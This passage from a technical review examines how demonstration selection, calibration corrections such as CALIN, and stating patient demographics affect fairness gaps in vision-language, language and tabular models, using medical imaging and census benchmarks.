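Balanced demonstrations greatly reduced the gap in MiniCPM and Phi, which started with the largest gaps. They increased it in Qwen-VL, Idefics3 and Qwen3-VL, and barely changed it in InternVL3.5. The increases resemble the finding in BiasICL that a balanced set can create a gap where there was almost none.

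The order of the examples may partly explain why the gaps grew in three models. Xiang and colleagues always alternated men and women and ended with a woman, so a model that continued the pattern would answer "his" and make more errors on women. All three models did make more errors on women. But random sets, which had no such pattern, also pushed these models in the same direction. Results also varied a lot between draws, with a standard deviation of 15 to 19 points for Qwen-VL and Qwen3-VL, so a developer who tried a single balanced set could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

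Balancing a tiny set of examples also failed to help larger models with rare anatomy. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on medical images of typical and atypical bodies. For 170 questions, the prompt included one typical and one atypical example with the correct answers, in random order. The models still did worse on atypical images. The result shows that one example of an uncommon case may not be enough for a model to recognise another, although rare anatomy is not a demographic group.

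### Why several attributes need many more examples

Balancing one attribute can leave another heavily skewed, as the 88% ethnicity imbalance in the extended version of FADS shows. To balance several at once, a developer needs examples of every combination. With $m$ examples of each, $L$ labels and attributes with $g_1, g_2, \ldots, g_k$ groups, the number of demonstrations is

$$N = m \times L \times g_1 \times g_2 \times \cdots \times g_k$$

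Two sexes, three races, two ethnicities and two labels make 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. One example of each combination would require 24 demonstrations, three times as many as in the main FADS test, and ten of each would require 240. Adding three age bands would triple both numbers.

Balancing each attribute separately takes fewer demonstrations. The following four patients, repeated for each of the three races, make a set of 12.

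| Sex | Ethnicity | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | Non-Hispanic | Healthy |
| Woman | Hispanic | Glaucoma |
| Man | Non-Hispanic | Glaucoma |
| Man | Hispanic | Healthy |

Half of the patients of each sex, ethnic group and race in the prompt have glaucoma, but all of the Hispanic women have it and none of the Hispanic men do. Checking one attribute at a time would miss this imbalance. If a model can recognise such combinations of attributes, group majority label bias could affect them as it affects single groups.

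A large prompt could be most useful for fairness when several attributes need to be balanced at once. Current context windows can hold 240 images, which leaves room to do this. Li and colleagues list extending FADS to multiple attributes as future work.

The pool of available examples may be the tighter limit. If the attributes in Luo and colleagues' data were independent and half the patients had glaucoma, the 7,000 training patients would include only about five Asian Hispanic men with the disease. A fully balanced set could then contain at most five patients from each combination of attributes and diagnosis, or 120 in total, without repeating anyone. Balanced examples may also differ in relevance, because the closest match among five patients will usually be less similar to the query than the closest among hundreds.

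Choosing a new set this large for every query would also take a lot of computation. Jiang and colleagues reduced the computation for long prompts by letting 50 queries share the same demonstrations, which is impossible if each query has its own. A single balanced set for all patients would avoid this problem and might lose little accuracy, since matching examples to the query helped much less with large sets in Bertsch and colleagues' text experiments. A useful next experiment would compare one fixed set of 240 demonstrations, balanced across all 24 combinations, with 240 random ones.

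## Evidence from text and tabular models

The fairness tests on images had small test groups and used at most about 160 demonstrations. Research on text and tables can use larger test groups and more demonstrations. A census table records each person's sex, so nobody has to judge it from a photograph, and test sets can include thousands of people. Models built for tables also accept thousands of rows as demonstrations, so researchers can test whether the number of demonstrations itself changes the gap between groups.

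Several of the experiments use Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census. The model uses a person's age, education, occupation and other details to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. For a language model, researchers write each row out as text. The fairness tests on language models date from 2022 to 2024, and newer models have replaced most of the ones tested. The results are still useful for understanding how demonstrations affect subgroup gaps, but not for judging how large those gaps are today.

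### One-sided and balanced prompts

In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) tested a version of GPT-3 on WinoBias, a set of sentences in which the model has to work out which of the people, mentioned by occupation, a pronoun refers to. The right answer fits a gender stereotype in half of the tests and contradicts one in the other half, so a model that ignored stereotypes would do equally well on both. The figures below are for the harder sentences, where grammar alone doesn't settle the answer.

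| 16 demonstrations | Accuracy when the answer fits the stereotype | Accuracy when it contradicts the stereotype | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of both kinds | 89.2% | 81.1% | 8.1 |
| Only answers that fit | 93.4% | 42.4% | 51.0 |
| Only answers that contradict | 50.8% | 80.8% | −30.0 |

The table shows that a one-sided prompt does harm, but because it has no zero-shot result, it does not show that a balanced prompt is better than one with no demonstrations. The order of the demonstrations also mattered. The gap was 8.1 points when they were shuffled, 13.2 when those that fit the stereotype came last, and 21.0 when those that contradict it came last. The last result is surprising because a model that copied its most recent examples should have had a smaller gap.

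Demonstrations with answers that contradict stereotypes do not always reduce a model's bias. In a second test, Si and colleagues used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about nine social categories such as age, race and religion. Some questions lack the information needed to answer them, so the correct choice is "cannot be determined". With eight demonstrations that gave stereotyped answers to such questions, the model's bias score on these questions was 24.7, where zero means no bias. With eight that gave answers contradicting the stereotype, the score was 23.6, still in the direction of the stereotype. Both sets led the model to stop choosing "cannot be determined", and it apparently relied on its existing associations instead. With a balanced set, which included questions with enough information, the score was 2.4.

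*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, measured the effect of base rates more directly. It tested the models on the Adult dataset with 32 demonstrations, the most that fit in the prompt. The researchers varied the gap between men's and women's rates of high income in the demonstrations. The 200 test cases had equal base rates for both sexes.

| Demonstrations | Equalized odds gap, GPT-3.5 | Equalized odds gap, GPT-4 |
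|---|---|---|
| None | 20 points | 26 points |
| 32, equal base rates | 6 points | 12 points |
| 32, men's base rate 50 points higher | 6 points | 14 points |
| 32, all men high earners and all women low earners | 20 points | 34 points |

Equal base rates reduced the gap in both models. The most lopsided prompt only brought GPT-3.5 back to its zero-shot gap, which suggests that the model already associated men with high incomes about that strongly. Accuracy was 7 to 9 points higher with the most lopsided prompt than with equal base rates, so someone who chose demonstrations for accuracy alone would have picked the least fair set. With 200 test cases, a difference between two groups' error rates can have a standard error of about 10 points, so the large changes are more reliable than the small ones.

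In another test, the researchers added balanced demonstrations to the prompt and used a test set whose base rates differed by 50 points. GPT-4's equalized odds gap fell from 95 points with no demonstrations to 27 with 16 and 13 with 32. Its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 75.0%. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because a person's sex helps to predict income in this test set but not in the demonstrations. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 9.5 points on this test set but by only 2 on the one with equal base rates.

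However, the improvement may be overstated. GPT-3.5's zero-shot accuracy and prediction gap in this comparison match the figures that *DecodingTrust* lists elsewhere for a more imbalanced test set, so the zero-shot results may come from different people than the few-shot results.

### Random demonstrations and flipped labels

Randomly chosen demonstrations can also narrow a gap between groups. In *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a new random set of 50 demonstrations for each query. They used Adult and COMPAS, a dataset about whether defendants in the United States reoffended within two years. They then repeated the test with every label in the prompt flipped, so that high earners, for example, were labelled as low earners. The table shows the share of people in each group whom the model correctly recognised.

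| People to recognise | No demonstrations | 50 random | 50 with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-earning women | 35.7% | 42.9% | 80.0% |
| High-earning men | 84.0% | 70.0% | 76.3% |
| African American defendants who did not reoffend | 56.0% | 49.5% | 48.1% |
| Other defendants who did not reoffend | 89.3% | 70.9% | 40.4% |

With ordinary labels, the gap on Adult shrank from 48 to 27 points, but two thirds of the change came from recognising fewer high-earning men. The model also wrongly labelled fewer men as high earners, and its accuracy on men still rose from 74.2% to 78.1%. On COMPAS, the gap shrank from 33 to 21 points through levelling down, as results worsened for both groups, but more for the better-served one.

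Flipping the labels nearly closed both gaps, which Liu and colleagues take as further evidence that the bias comes from the model itself. A simple calculation shows why wrong labels can shrink a gap without making a model fairer. Suppose that they make the model reverse its usual answer for a share $q$ of people, regardless of group. If $r_g$ is the share of group $g$ that normally gets the positive answer, the new share is $r'_g = (1-q)r_g + q(1-r_g)$. The prediction gap and the accuracy $A$ then become

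$$r'_b - r'_a = (1-2q)(r_b - r_a), \qquad A' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2q)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When $q$ is one half, the gap disappears and accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. If the model reverses more than half of its answers, the gap changes direction and accuracy drops below 50%. Both happened on COMPAS, where accuracy fell to 48.2% for African American defendants and 41.2% for other defendants.

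On Adult, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 68.2% for women and from 78.1% to 61.4% for men. Reversed answers can't fully explain these results, because the model recognised far more high-earning women than before. Majority label bias probably contributed. Most people in Adult are low earners, so flipping the labels fills the prompt with people labelled as high earners and makes the model more likely to predict a high income for everyone.

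Flipping labels also failed on the third dataset, German Credit, which concerns loan applicants. In Liu and colleagues' results, the gap between women and men who were good credit risks grew from 0.3 to 17.0 points, although they write that flipping reduced bias on all three datasets. Even where flipping narrows a gap, it is useless in medicine, because it would mean showing the model cancers labelled as benign.

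### Equal numbers from each group

The most obvious way to curate examples is to include equal numbers of people from each group. Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, compared this with four other ways of choosing ten demonstrations. They tested 12 language models on three text tasks: detecting offensive posts about different racial groups, identifying a person's occupation from a biography, and judging whether a tweet is happy or sad. For the tweets, the groups were two dialects of English, used as a rough proxy for race. The table gives the largest difference between groups in the share of cases the model correctly recognised, averaged over the models.

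| Ten demonstrations | Offensive posts | Biographies | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 13.4 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Random | 21.1 | 11.8 | 2.9 |
| Similar to the query | 22.5 | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| As varied as possible | 22.7 | 11.6 | 3.3 |
| From the query's own group | 20.0 | 10.8 | 5.4 |
| Representative of all groups | 17.8 | 10.4 | 3.2 |

No rule performed best on all three tasks. The representative sets, which had five women and five men in the biography task, produced a slightly smaller gap than random sets on two tasks and a slightly larger one on the third. Results also varied by model. On offensive posts, the representative set reduced the gap from 26.0 to 20.5 points in davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, but increased it from 19.5 to 21.4 in GPT-3.5.

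Zero-shot prompts look fairest on two tasks partly because some models could hardly do the tasks without demonstrations. On biographies, the average F1 score rose from 38.8 without demonstrations to 66.0 with random ones. Alpaca-7B had a zero-shot F1 score of only 2.3, which leaves little room for a gap between groups. But two stronger models, davinci-003 and GPT-3.5, also had smaller gaps on offensive posts without demonstrations than with random ones.

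Giving the disadvantaged group more than half of the prompt examples does not clearly help either. In *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, Hu, Liu and Du compared balanced sets with sets containing only women. These are their results for GPT-3.5 on the Adult dataset.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy | Prediction gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
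| None | 68.6% | 22.3 | 32.0 |
| Half women, half men | 73.1% | 16.9 | 18.8 |
| Only women, half of them high earners | 73.3% | 15.8 | 18.6 |
| Only women, all low earners | 72.3% | 15.6 | 19.1 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that prioritising the minority group makes the model fairer, but nearly all of the improvement came from having any demonstrations at all. The published fractions imply a test set of 512 people, 128 in each combination of sex and income. One person therefore changes an error rate by 0.8 points, which is more than the 0.2-point difference between the balanced sets and the women-only sets.

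In a second, more informative experiment, Hu and colleagues took a set of demonstrations containing only women and changed the stated sex to "male" and nothing else. The equalized odds gap rose from 16.4 to 26.6 points, about the same as with a set of real men (25.8). When they relabelled the real men as women, the gap fell to 21.1. The stated sex alone can therefore have a large effect, though this test used only one random draw for each set.

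They also changed the income labels so that everyone in the prompt had the same income. The gap grew in three of four such tests, which is further evidence against using wrong labels to reduce it.

### Why head counts may not be enough

In the tests by Si and colleagues and in *DecodingTrust*, the balanced sets that clearly helped had balanced answers within each group. Including equal numbers of women and men does not achieve this. Suppose a dataset has 7,000 men, of whom 30% are high earners, and 3,000 women, of whom 10% are. If a developer keeps 3,000 of each at random, about 30% of the men and 10% of the women will still be high earners, so the model can learn the same association between sex and income as before.

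Results from tabular foundation models fit this explanation. These models learn to predict a missing column by training on an enormous number of tables, often artificial ones. The user supplies labelled rows as demonstrations and an unlabelled row as the query. In *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) tested three of these models on eight datasets with 990 to 202,599 rows, repeating each test ten times with different random splits. Five datasets come from a US census survey, and the others cover diabetes, credit risk and descriptions of faces.

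They compared random demonstrations with three ways of making predictions fairer: including equal numbers from each group, removing correlations with the group, and choosing people whose group is hard to guess. The table shows averages, over the eight datasets, of the published results for TabPFNv2, a model that accepts up to 10,000 rows.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy | Prediction gap | Equalized odds gap |
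|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.9% | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Equal numbers from each group | 76.9% | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Correlations removed | 77.0% | 9.3 | 10.9 |
| Group hard to guess | 76.0% | 4.8 | 6.4 |

Kenfack and colleagues describe the effect of equal numbers as a marginal improvement, but on average both gaps became slightly larger. The equalized odds gap grew on seven of the eight datasets, mostly by less than the variation between runs. They argue that under-representation is not the main cause of the disparity, and that the data also reflect historical inequality and flawed measurement. They did not test equal base rates within each group, which would have shown whether a different form of balancing changed the result.

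### Why removing correlations can backfire

Correlation removal tries to hide a person's group by adjusting every other column. Let $s$ be the group, coded as 0 for women and 1 for men, and $\bar{s}$ its average. For each column $z$, the method first finds the weight $w$ that best predicts $z$ from $s - \bar{s}$. It then subtracts the predicted part and drops the column for sex:

$$z^* = z - (s - \bar{s})\,w$$

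Suppose half of the people in a dataset are men, and men work an average of 5.4 more hours a week than women. The weight is then 5.4, and the method subtracts 2.7 hours from every man and adds 2.7 to every woman. A 40-hour week becomes 37.3 for a man and 42.7 for a woman. This makes the two averages equal and removes the linear correlation between working hours and sex.

But if the original hours were whole numbers, every man's value now ends in .3 and every woman's in .7. A linear model can't use this pattern, but a more flexible one can use it to identify each person's sex perfectly. The method also applies the same adjustment to the query, so someone must know the new person's sex, and the model then receives that information indirectly through the adjusted value.

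Kenfack and colleagues confirmed that group membership leaks in this way. On a census task about income, TabPFN predicted a person's sex from the other columns with 77% accuracy before the adjustment and 100% after it. The prediction gap for income rose from 14.2 to 26.8 points. After the adjustment, the model could recover the group perfectly on all eight datasets, but the prediction gap grew substantially on only four.

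Adjusting the demonstrations but not the query removes the leak. On the income task, the model's accuracy at predicting sex fell to 54%, and its income predictions were fairer than with unadjusted data. Kenfack and colleagues recommend this version, which also doesn't require knowing the new person's group.

### Choosing people whose group is hard to guess

The third method leaves the rows unchanged and picks demonstrations that reveal little about the group. It works in four steps.

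1. Set aside 20% of the data and train a classifier on half of it to predict the group from the other columns. For each person it gives a probability $\hat{p}$ that $s = 1$.
2. On the other half, calculate the error $|s - \hat{p}|$ for each person.
3. Find the threshold $\tau$ that 95% of these errors do not exceed. More generally, the share is $1 - \epsilon$, and the researchers set $\epsilon$ to 0.05.
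4. For each possible demonstration, check which values of $s$ lie within $\tau$ of $\hat{p}$. Keep the person only if both 0 and 1 do.

If $\tau$ is 0.8, the method keeps everyone whose probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. It keeps a person with a probability of 0.6, since the distances to 0 and 1 are 0.6 and 0.4. It drops a person with a probability of 0.9 because the distance to 0 is 0.9, which exceeds $\tau$. The prompt then consists mostly of people whose sex is hard to predict from their jobs, hours and education, which makes it harder for the model to learn a link between sex and income.

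By these formulas, a smaller $\epsilon$ raises the threshold and keeps more people. Kenfack and colleagues state the opposite, so anyone who uses the method should check how many demonstrations are left.

This was the only one of the three methods that reduced both average gaps, though it lowered accuracy by about one point. On the income task, the prediction gap fell from 14.2 to 8.9 points. But on a task about public health insurance, accuracy fell by 3.1 points and the equalized odds gap rose from 5.2 to 7.8. The explanation for why the method works is also incomplete. On a task about whether people had moved house, the average gap shrank even though the model could still predict sex as well as before, but the change was smaller than the variation between runs.

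*Fair In-Context Learning via Latent Concept Variables* (Bhaila, Van and colleagues, 2024) addresses bias in how demonstrations are chosen for language models. Some selection methods first learn a compact representation of the task from the data, then choose the demonstrations that best match it. If the data link high incomes with men, the representation may include that link, and the chosen demonstrations may reinforce it. The paper proposes learning the representation from data augmented to weaken the link.

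The following results on the Adult dataset come from different papers, so only comparisons within each model are reliable. The equal opportunity gap is the difference between the shares of high-earning women and high-earning men that the model classifies correctly.

| Model and demonstrations | Accuracy | Prediction gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, ordinary | 76.0% | 14.0 | 11.0 |
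| LLaMA-2-13B, method of Bhaila and colleagues | 75.7% | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| TabPFN, random | 85.7% | 17.0 | 8.8 |
| TabPFN, group hard to guess | 82.1% | 5.5 | 3.9 |

In a follow-up, *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) built fairness into the model's training instead of relying on the choice of demonstrations. They trained a small model, FairTFM, on artificial tables, and in each table they picked a random column to stand in for a sensitive attribute such as sex. They trained one part of the model to predict the label and another to predict the sensitive attribute. They reversed the learning signal from the second part before it reached the rest of the model, which therefore learned to discard whatever would help identify the attribute. A user only has to mark the sensitive column in the demonstrations, and the query doesn't need to include it.

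The researchers tested FairTFM on 120 census tasks and 12 others. On the census tasks, its fairness gaps were 32% to 75% smaller than those of TabPFNv2.5, the strongest ordinary tabular model, and its accuracy was 2% to 11% lower. TabPFNv2.5 and another recent model, TabICLv2, were the most accurate and among the least fair, so making tabular models more accurate has not been enough to make them fair. Conventional models with fairness constraints did better than FairTFM on some measures when the sensitive attribute was age.

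### Thousands of demonstrations

Kenfack and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of size, giving TabPFN between 100 and 5,000 rows as demonstrations. Accuracy rose substantially, especially at the lower end of that range, while the gaps between groups grew slightly at first and levelled off at about 700 rows. The methods ranked the same at every size, with correlation removal the least fair and the selection of hard-to-guess people the fairest.

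One would expect this from TabPFN, which learned only from artificial tables and so has no stereotypes about women and men to unlearn. Any gap must come from patterns in the demonstrations, and more rows make those patterns clearer. Language models, however, also have associations from their training. Without demonstrations, GPT-3.5 had a gap of 48 points in recognising high earners in Adult, and the 50 random demonstrations reduced it to 27. A small neural network trained on the dataset had a gap of about 12. Larger sets might therefore bring a biased model's gap closer to the one in the data, but there is little reason to expect them to reduce it further unless someone also changes the patterns in the data.

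Testing this would require a language model that keeps learning from hundreds of rows. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *MachineLearningLM* that the accuracy of ordinary language models on tables often stops rising after a handful of demonstrations. After they trained Qwen-2.5-7B further on millions of artificial tables, its accuracy rose steadily from 8 to 1,024 demonstrations. They did not measure fairness, but a model like theirs would make the experiment possible.

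### From tables to images

Of these findings, the effect of base rates within groups is the most likely to carry over to images, since *DecodingTrust* found it in text and BiasICL found it in photographs. The size of the effect may differ, because a text prompt states the group, whereas a vision-language model has to infer it from pixels. In the relabelling experiment by Hu and colleagues, the word for the group was enough to change the gap by several points.

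Images also do not allow the simplest precaution, which is to remove the information about group membership. When Liu and colleagues removed the sex column from the Adult dataset, GPT-3.5's zero-shot gap between men and women in recognising high earners fell from 48 to 27 points. The rest of the gap probably remained because other columns reveal a person's sex, such as one that lists family roles like husband and wife. Skin tone cannot be removed from a photograph of a skin lesion in the same way, because it is part of the evidence the model needs.

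Correlation removal has no direct equivalent for images in a prompt. The closest might be to edit all the photographs to the same skin tone, but the tabular results suggest that an edit which depends on the group can leave traces that identify the group. A model could learn to recognise the editing even if a person would not notice it.

Choosing examples of people whose group is hard to guess is possible with images, but it could do harm in dermatology. A classifier is least certain about skin tones in the middle of the range, so the method would tend to remove the lightest and darkest skin from the prompt. If a model learns mainly from demonstrations that resemble the query, the prompt would lose the examples most useful for patients with dark skin. On chest X-rays, where even the model has difficulty recognising a patient's sex, the method might do little harm, but there would also be less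 bias of this kind to remove.

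## Unequal confidence and corrections made outside the demonstrations

Developers usually choose demonstrations to change a model's answers. They can also keep the same demonstrations and correct the model's confidence, name the patient's group in the question, or change the model's weights.

### Why equal accuracy is not enough

Testoni and Calixto (2026) point out in *Calibrated?* that clinical systems often use a model's confidence to decide which cases to pass to a doctor. Suppose a hospital sends a doctor every answer below 80% confidence, and the model is right for 80 of 100 patients in each of two groups.

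| | Answers with 90% confidence | Answers with 65% confidence | Errors the doctor sees | Errors nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 (54 right) | 40 (26 right) | 14 | 6 |
| Group B | 100 (80 right) | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Accuracy is equal, but more than three times as many errors go unchecked in group B.

People also react to the confidence an AI displays. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2025 study of breast cancer care, found that participants agreed less with the AI and took longer to diagnose when it showed low confidence. They performed slightly worse when it showed high confidence, possibly because they relied too much on a system that was right about 80% of the time.

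Overconfidence is still common in recent open models. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, 2026) tested three families of vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, and found that neither larger models nor different prompts solved the problem. Some commercial models may have improved. On text-only medical questions, *When Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini was consistently overconfident, while GPT-5's confidence was slightly below its accuracy.

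### Calibration gaps with four demonstrations

Shen, Szeto and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing and Mitigating Calibration Biases and Demographic Unfairness*, measured how calibration differs between patient groups when the prompt contains demonstrations. They gave GPT-4o-mini four random demonstrations and asked it to detect glaucoma in 364 retinal images, skin cancer in 1,062 photographs and fluid around the lungs in 1,062 chest X-rays. The prompts stated each patient's sex or age group, with ages split at 60.

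They measured confidence as the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as the next token, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. For each group $g$, they calculated a calibration error $\varepsilon_g$, the average distance between confidence and accuracy. The calibration gap between two groups is $|\varepsilon_a - \varepsilon_b|$. With more than two groups, it is the average of this difference over all pairs.

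The table compares ordinary prompting with the researchers' correction method, CALIN. All columns except accuracy are in percentage points.

| Images and method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Gap by sex | Gap by age | Gap by sex and age together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, ordinary | 78.3% | 19.1 | 4.8 | 19.4 | 15.2 |
| Retina, CALIN | 78.6% | 6.0 | 1.5 | 9.5 | 6.1 |
| Skin, ordinary | 74.8% | 23.7 | 5.0 | 30.3 | 20.7 |
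| Skin, CALIN | 74.8% | 2.7 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Chest, ordinary | 66.4% | 28.1 | 4.9 | 23.3 | 16.3 |
| Chest, CALIN | 68.6% | 17.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 3.5 |

Before correction, calibration error differed between age groups by 19 to 30 points, probably more because of differences in accuracy than in confidence. If the model was overconfident throughout on the skin images, its confidence averaged about 98% (74.8% accuracy plus 23.7 points of calibration error), so the average in each age group must also have been close to 98%. A 30-point gap in calibration error would then mean that accuracy differed by roughly 30 points, for example 92% for younger patients and 61% for older ones. Shen and colleagues do not report accuracy by age.

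CALIN left the number of correct answers on the skin images unchanged at 794 of 1,062, so any large accuracy gap between the age groups probably remained. Better calibration would still help, because doctors could tell in which group the model makes more mistakes.

### How CALIN works

CALIN needs no labelled examples beyond the demonstrations. It estimates how far the model's output is skewed towards one answer before the model is given an image, then corrects for that skew.

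1. Keep the demonstrations in the prompt, but ask about no image in particular, for example "Does an arbitrary fundus show glaucoma?" (The fundus is the back of the eye.) Call the probability of answer $k$ to this blank query $b_k$. CALIN assumes that it should be the same for every answer, so 50% if there are two.
2. Calculate a multiplier for each answer, $u_k = 1/b_k$. An answer that the model favours without evidence gets a smaller multiplier.
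3. Repeat the blank query for each group, for example by asking about an arbitrary fundus "of a male". If the answer is $b_{g,k}$, the group's own multiplier is $s_{g,k} = 1/b_{g,k}$.
4. Blend the two. If $\alpha$ is the largest difference between any group multiplier and the corresponding general one, the final multiplier is

$$c_{g,k} = u_k + (s_{g,k} - u_k)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{|s_{g,k} - u_k|}{\sqrt{\alpha}+1}\right)$$

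5. For a real patient, multiply the model's probabilities $p_k$ by these numbers and apply the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into probabilities:

$$p'_k = \frac{\exp(c_{g,k}\,p_k)}{\sum_j \exp(c_{g,j}\,p_j)}$$

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) to glaucoma and healthy on the blank query, so the multipliers are 1.25 and 5. For a real photograph, it assigns (0.7, 0.3). Multiplying gives (0.875, 1.5), and the softmax turns this into about (0.35, 0.65). The diagnosis changes from glaucoma to healthy because the model assigned glaucoma a lower probability with the photograph than without one.

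That case uses only the general correction. Now suppose the blank answers are (0.7, 0.3) for men and (0.9, 0.1) for women. The table shows the corrected probability of glaucoma for the same photograph.

| Patient | Group multipliers | Blended multipliers | Group correction only | Blended correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 1.43 and 3.33 | 1.42 and 4.00 | 50% | 45% |
| Woman | 1.11 and 10 | 1.12 and 6.07 | 10% | 26% |

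The blend limits the influence of extreme blank answers. A blank answer of (0.99, 0.01) would give a multiplier of 100, and a small change in such an answer can greatly change the multiplier. In the example, the women's second multiplier differs from the general one by 5, and CALIN keeps about a fifth of that difference. The men's differs by 1.67, and CALIN keeps 60% of that.

Because the demonstrations stay in the prompt, the blank query should also reflect any bias towards each group's majority label. If the demonstrations show more cancer in one group, the model will probably favour cancer in that group's blank query, and CALIN will correct in the opposite direction. Shen and colleagues did not vary the labels to test this.

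The assumption of even odds is questionable. It is based on the fact that nobody can identify the correct label without seeing the image, but if 10% of patients have glaucoma, the best estimate without an image is 10%. Assuming even odds would also remove a model's correct expectation that older patients have more disease.

### Where the improvement comes from

The softmax lowers high confidence even when the blank answer is perfectly even. Both multipliers are then 2, and with two possible answers the formula becomes

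$$p' = \frac{1}{1+\exp(2-4p)}$$

An answer with 60% confidence stays at 60%, but 98% becomes 87% and 100% becomes 88%. On the skin images, where confidence averaged about 98%, this adjustment alone would roughly halve the calibration error without using any information about groups.

Shen and colleagues tested each part of CALIN separately on the skin images. Every version below except ordinary prompting includes the softmax.

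| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | Gap by sex | Gap by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 74.8% | 23.7 | 5.0 | 30.3 |
| General correction only | 74.3% | 22.6 | 5.5 | 29.8 |
| Group correction only | 64.9% | 14.1 | 0.8 | 22.7 |
| Blended (CALIN) | 74.8% | 2.7 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

With only the general correction, the calibration error fell by about one point and the age gap by half a point, so adding a softmax doesn't fully explain the improvement. The group correction did more, but 105 more patients received a wrong answer. Only the blend reduced the calibration error and the age gap sharply without losing accuracy.

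The comparison does not separate the effect of the softmax from that of the multipliers, though, and the multipliers determine how far the softmax lowers confidence. In the example, where the blank answer is (0.8, 0.2), the corrected confidence can't exceed 78% for "glaucoma" but can reach 99% for "healthy". The blend may have worked well partly because its multipliers happened to lower confidence for everyone by about the right amount.

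For example, assigning 75% confidence to every answer about the skin images would bring the overall calibration error close to zero. If accuracy is 92% in one age group and 61% in the other, the model would be underconfident by 17 points in the first and overconfident by 14 in the second. The calibration gap would be only 3 points, about the same as with CALIN, because it ignores the direction of the errors.

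The chest X-rays are better evidence for CALIN. If the model was still overconfident there after correction, its confidence averaged about 86%. Assigning 86% confidence to every patient's prediction would have left nearly all of the 23-point age gap, but CALIN reduced it to 1.6 points. Comparing CALIN with a single correction of the same average strength for all patients would show how much the group information adds.

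Small test groups also call for caution, because the usual measure of calibration error is higher in small samples even when a model is equally well calibrated for everyone. Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on a Brazilian dataset with about 20 times as many light-skinned as dark-skinned patients. Calibration appeared worse on dark skin, but the difference disappeared when they compared equal numbers of patients. They also found that the distortion from small samples matters more once a model is well calibrated.

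Shen and colleagues' groups are closer in size, with 472 younger and 590 older patients in the skin test, so a 30-point gap can't be an artefact of this kind. The 3-point gap after correction is about as large as the standard error of the difference in accuracy between those groups, so the true gap could be zero or several points.

### What CALIN requires

Unlike random or balanced demonstrations, CALIN requires the new patient's sex or age group and the probability of each possible answer, which not every commercial provider reveals. It also needs new blank queries whenever the demonstrations change, so choosing a fresh set for each patient would take more computation.

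All the results come from one model with four demonstrations. MICCAI reviewers criticized the use of only one model, and one recommended rejection partly because the comparison methods were weak. Shen and colleagues replied that no established method existed for this problem and that their general correction extends an earlier one for text models. They left other models for later work. These results don't show whether a set of several hundred demonstrations would shrink the calibration gaps by itself, or whether CALIN would still help if it did.

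### Naming the patient's group

A much simpler remedy is to mention the patient's group in the question. Yang, Liu and colleagues tried this with CheXzero, a chest X-ray model, in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025). CheXzero compares an X-ray with two sentences, such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia", and picks the closer match. It doesn't write answers or learn from demonstrations.

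Without group names, CheXzero was about as accurate as radiologists on several findings but had larger gaps between groups than they did. It more often missed disease in women, Black patients and people aged 18 to 40. On a Spanish dataset, Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings that the model recognised reasonably well. For 31 of these, the share of cases it missed differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men, and for 45 it differed by more than 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults. Some of the age gaps are probably based on very few patients. One gap of 100 points was for a finding with only 163 images across all ages.

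They then added the patient's group to the sentences, as in "The female patient has pneumonia". The gaps shrank for lung opacity (a cloudy area on the X-ray) and for X-rays with no finding, but not for pneumonia. They say overall performance was maintained, but their text includes no figures for the changes. The method requires only the patient's group and a few extra words, but a hospital would have to test it on each finding unless it could predict which ones would benefit.

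Naming the group can also distort answers. Testoni and Calixto added one irrelevant sentence about a patient's sexual orientation or religion to 2,364 medical exam questions. When the sentence described the patient as homosexual, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 3.1 points, while its confidence fell by only 0.1. Describing the patient as heterosexual produced about half that loss in accuracy, so part of the effect may come from adding any such sentence. GPT-5.1 lost 1.4 points on multiple-choice questions and 3.8 on open-ended ones. In one open-ended case, it replaced a correct explanation of kidney failure with one involving HIV, which nothing in the question supported, and remained highly confident.

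The effects look smaller with images. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) showed 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and varied only the patient's stated race and sex. All three models changed some recommendations, and Claude's and GPT-5.4's stated confidence also shifted. For patients described as Hispanic, GPT-5.4's average rating of how invasive the treatment should be rose by 0.05 on a five-point scale. The study did not measure accuracy, so these shifts could be improvements or errors.

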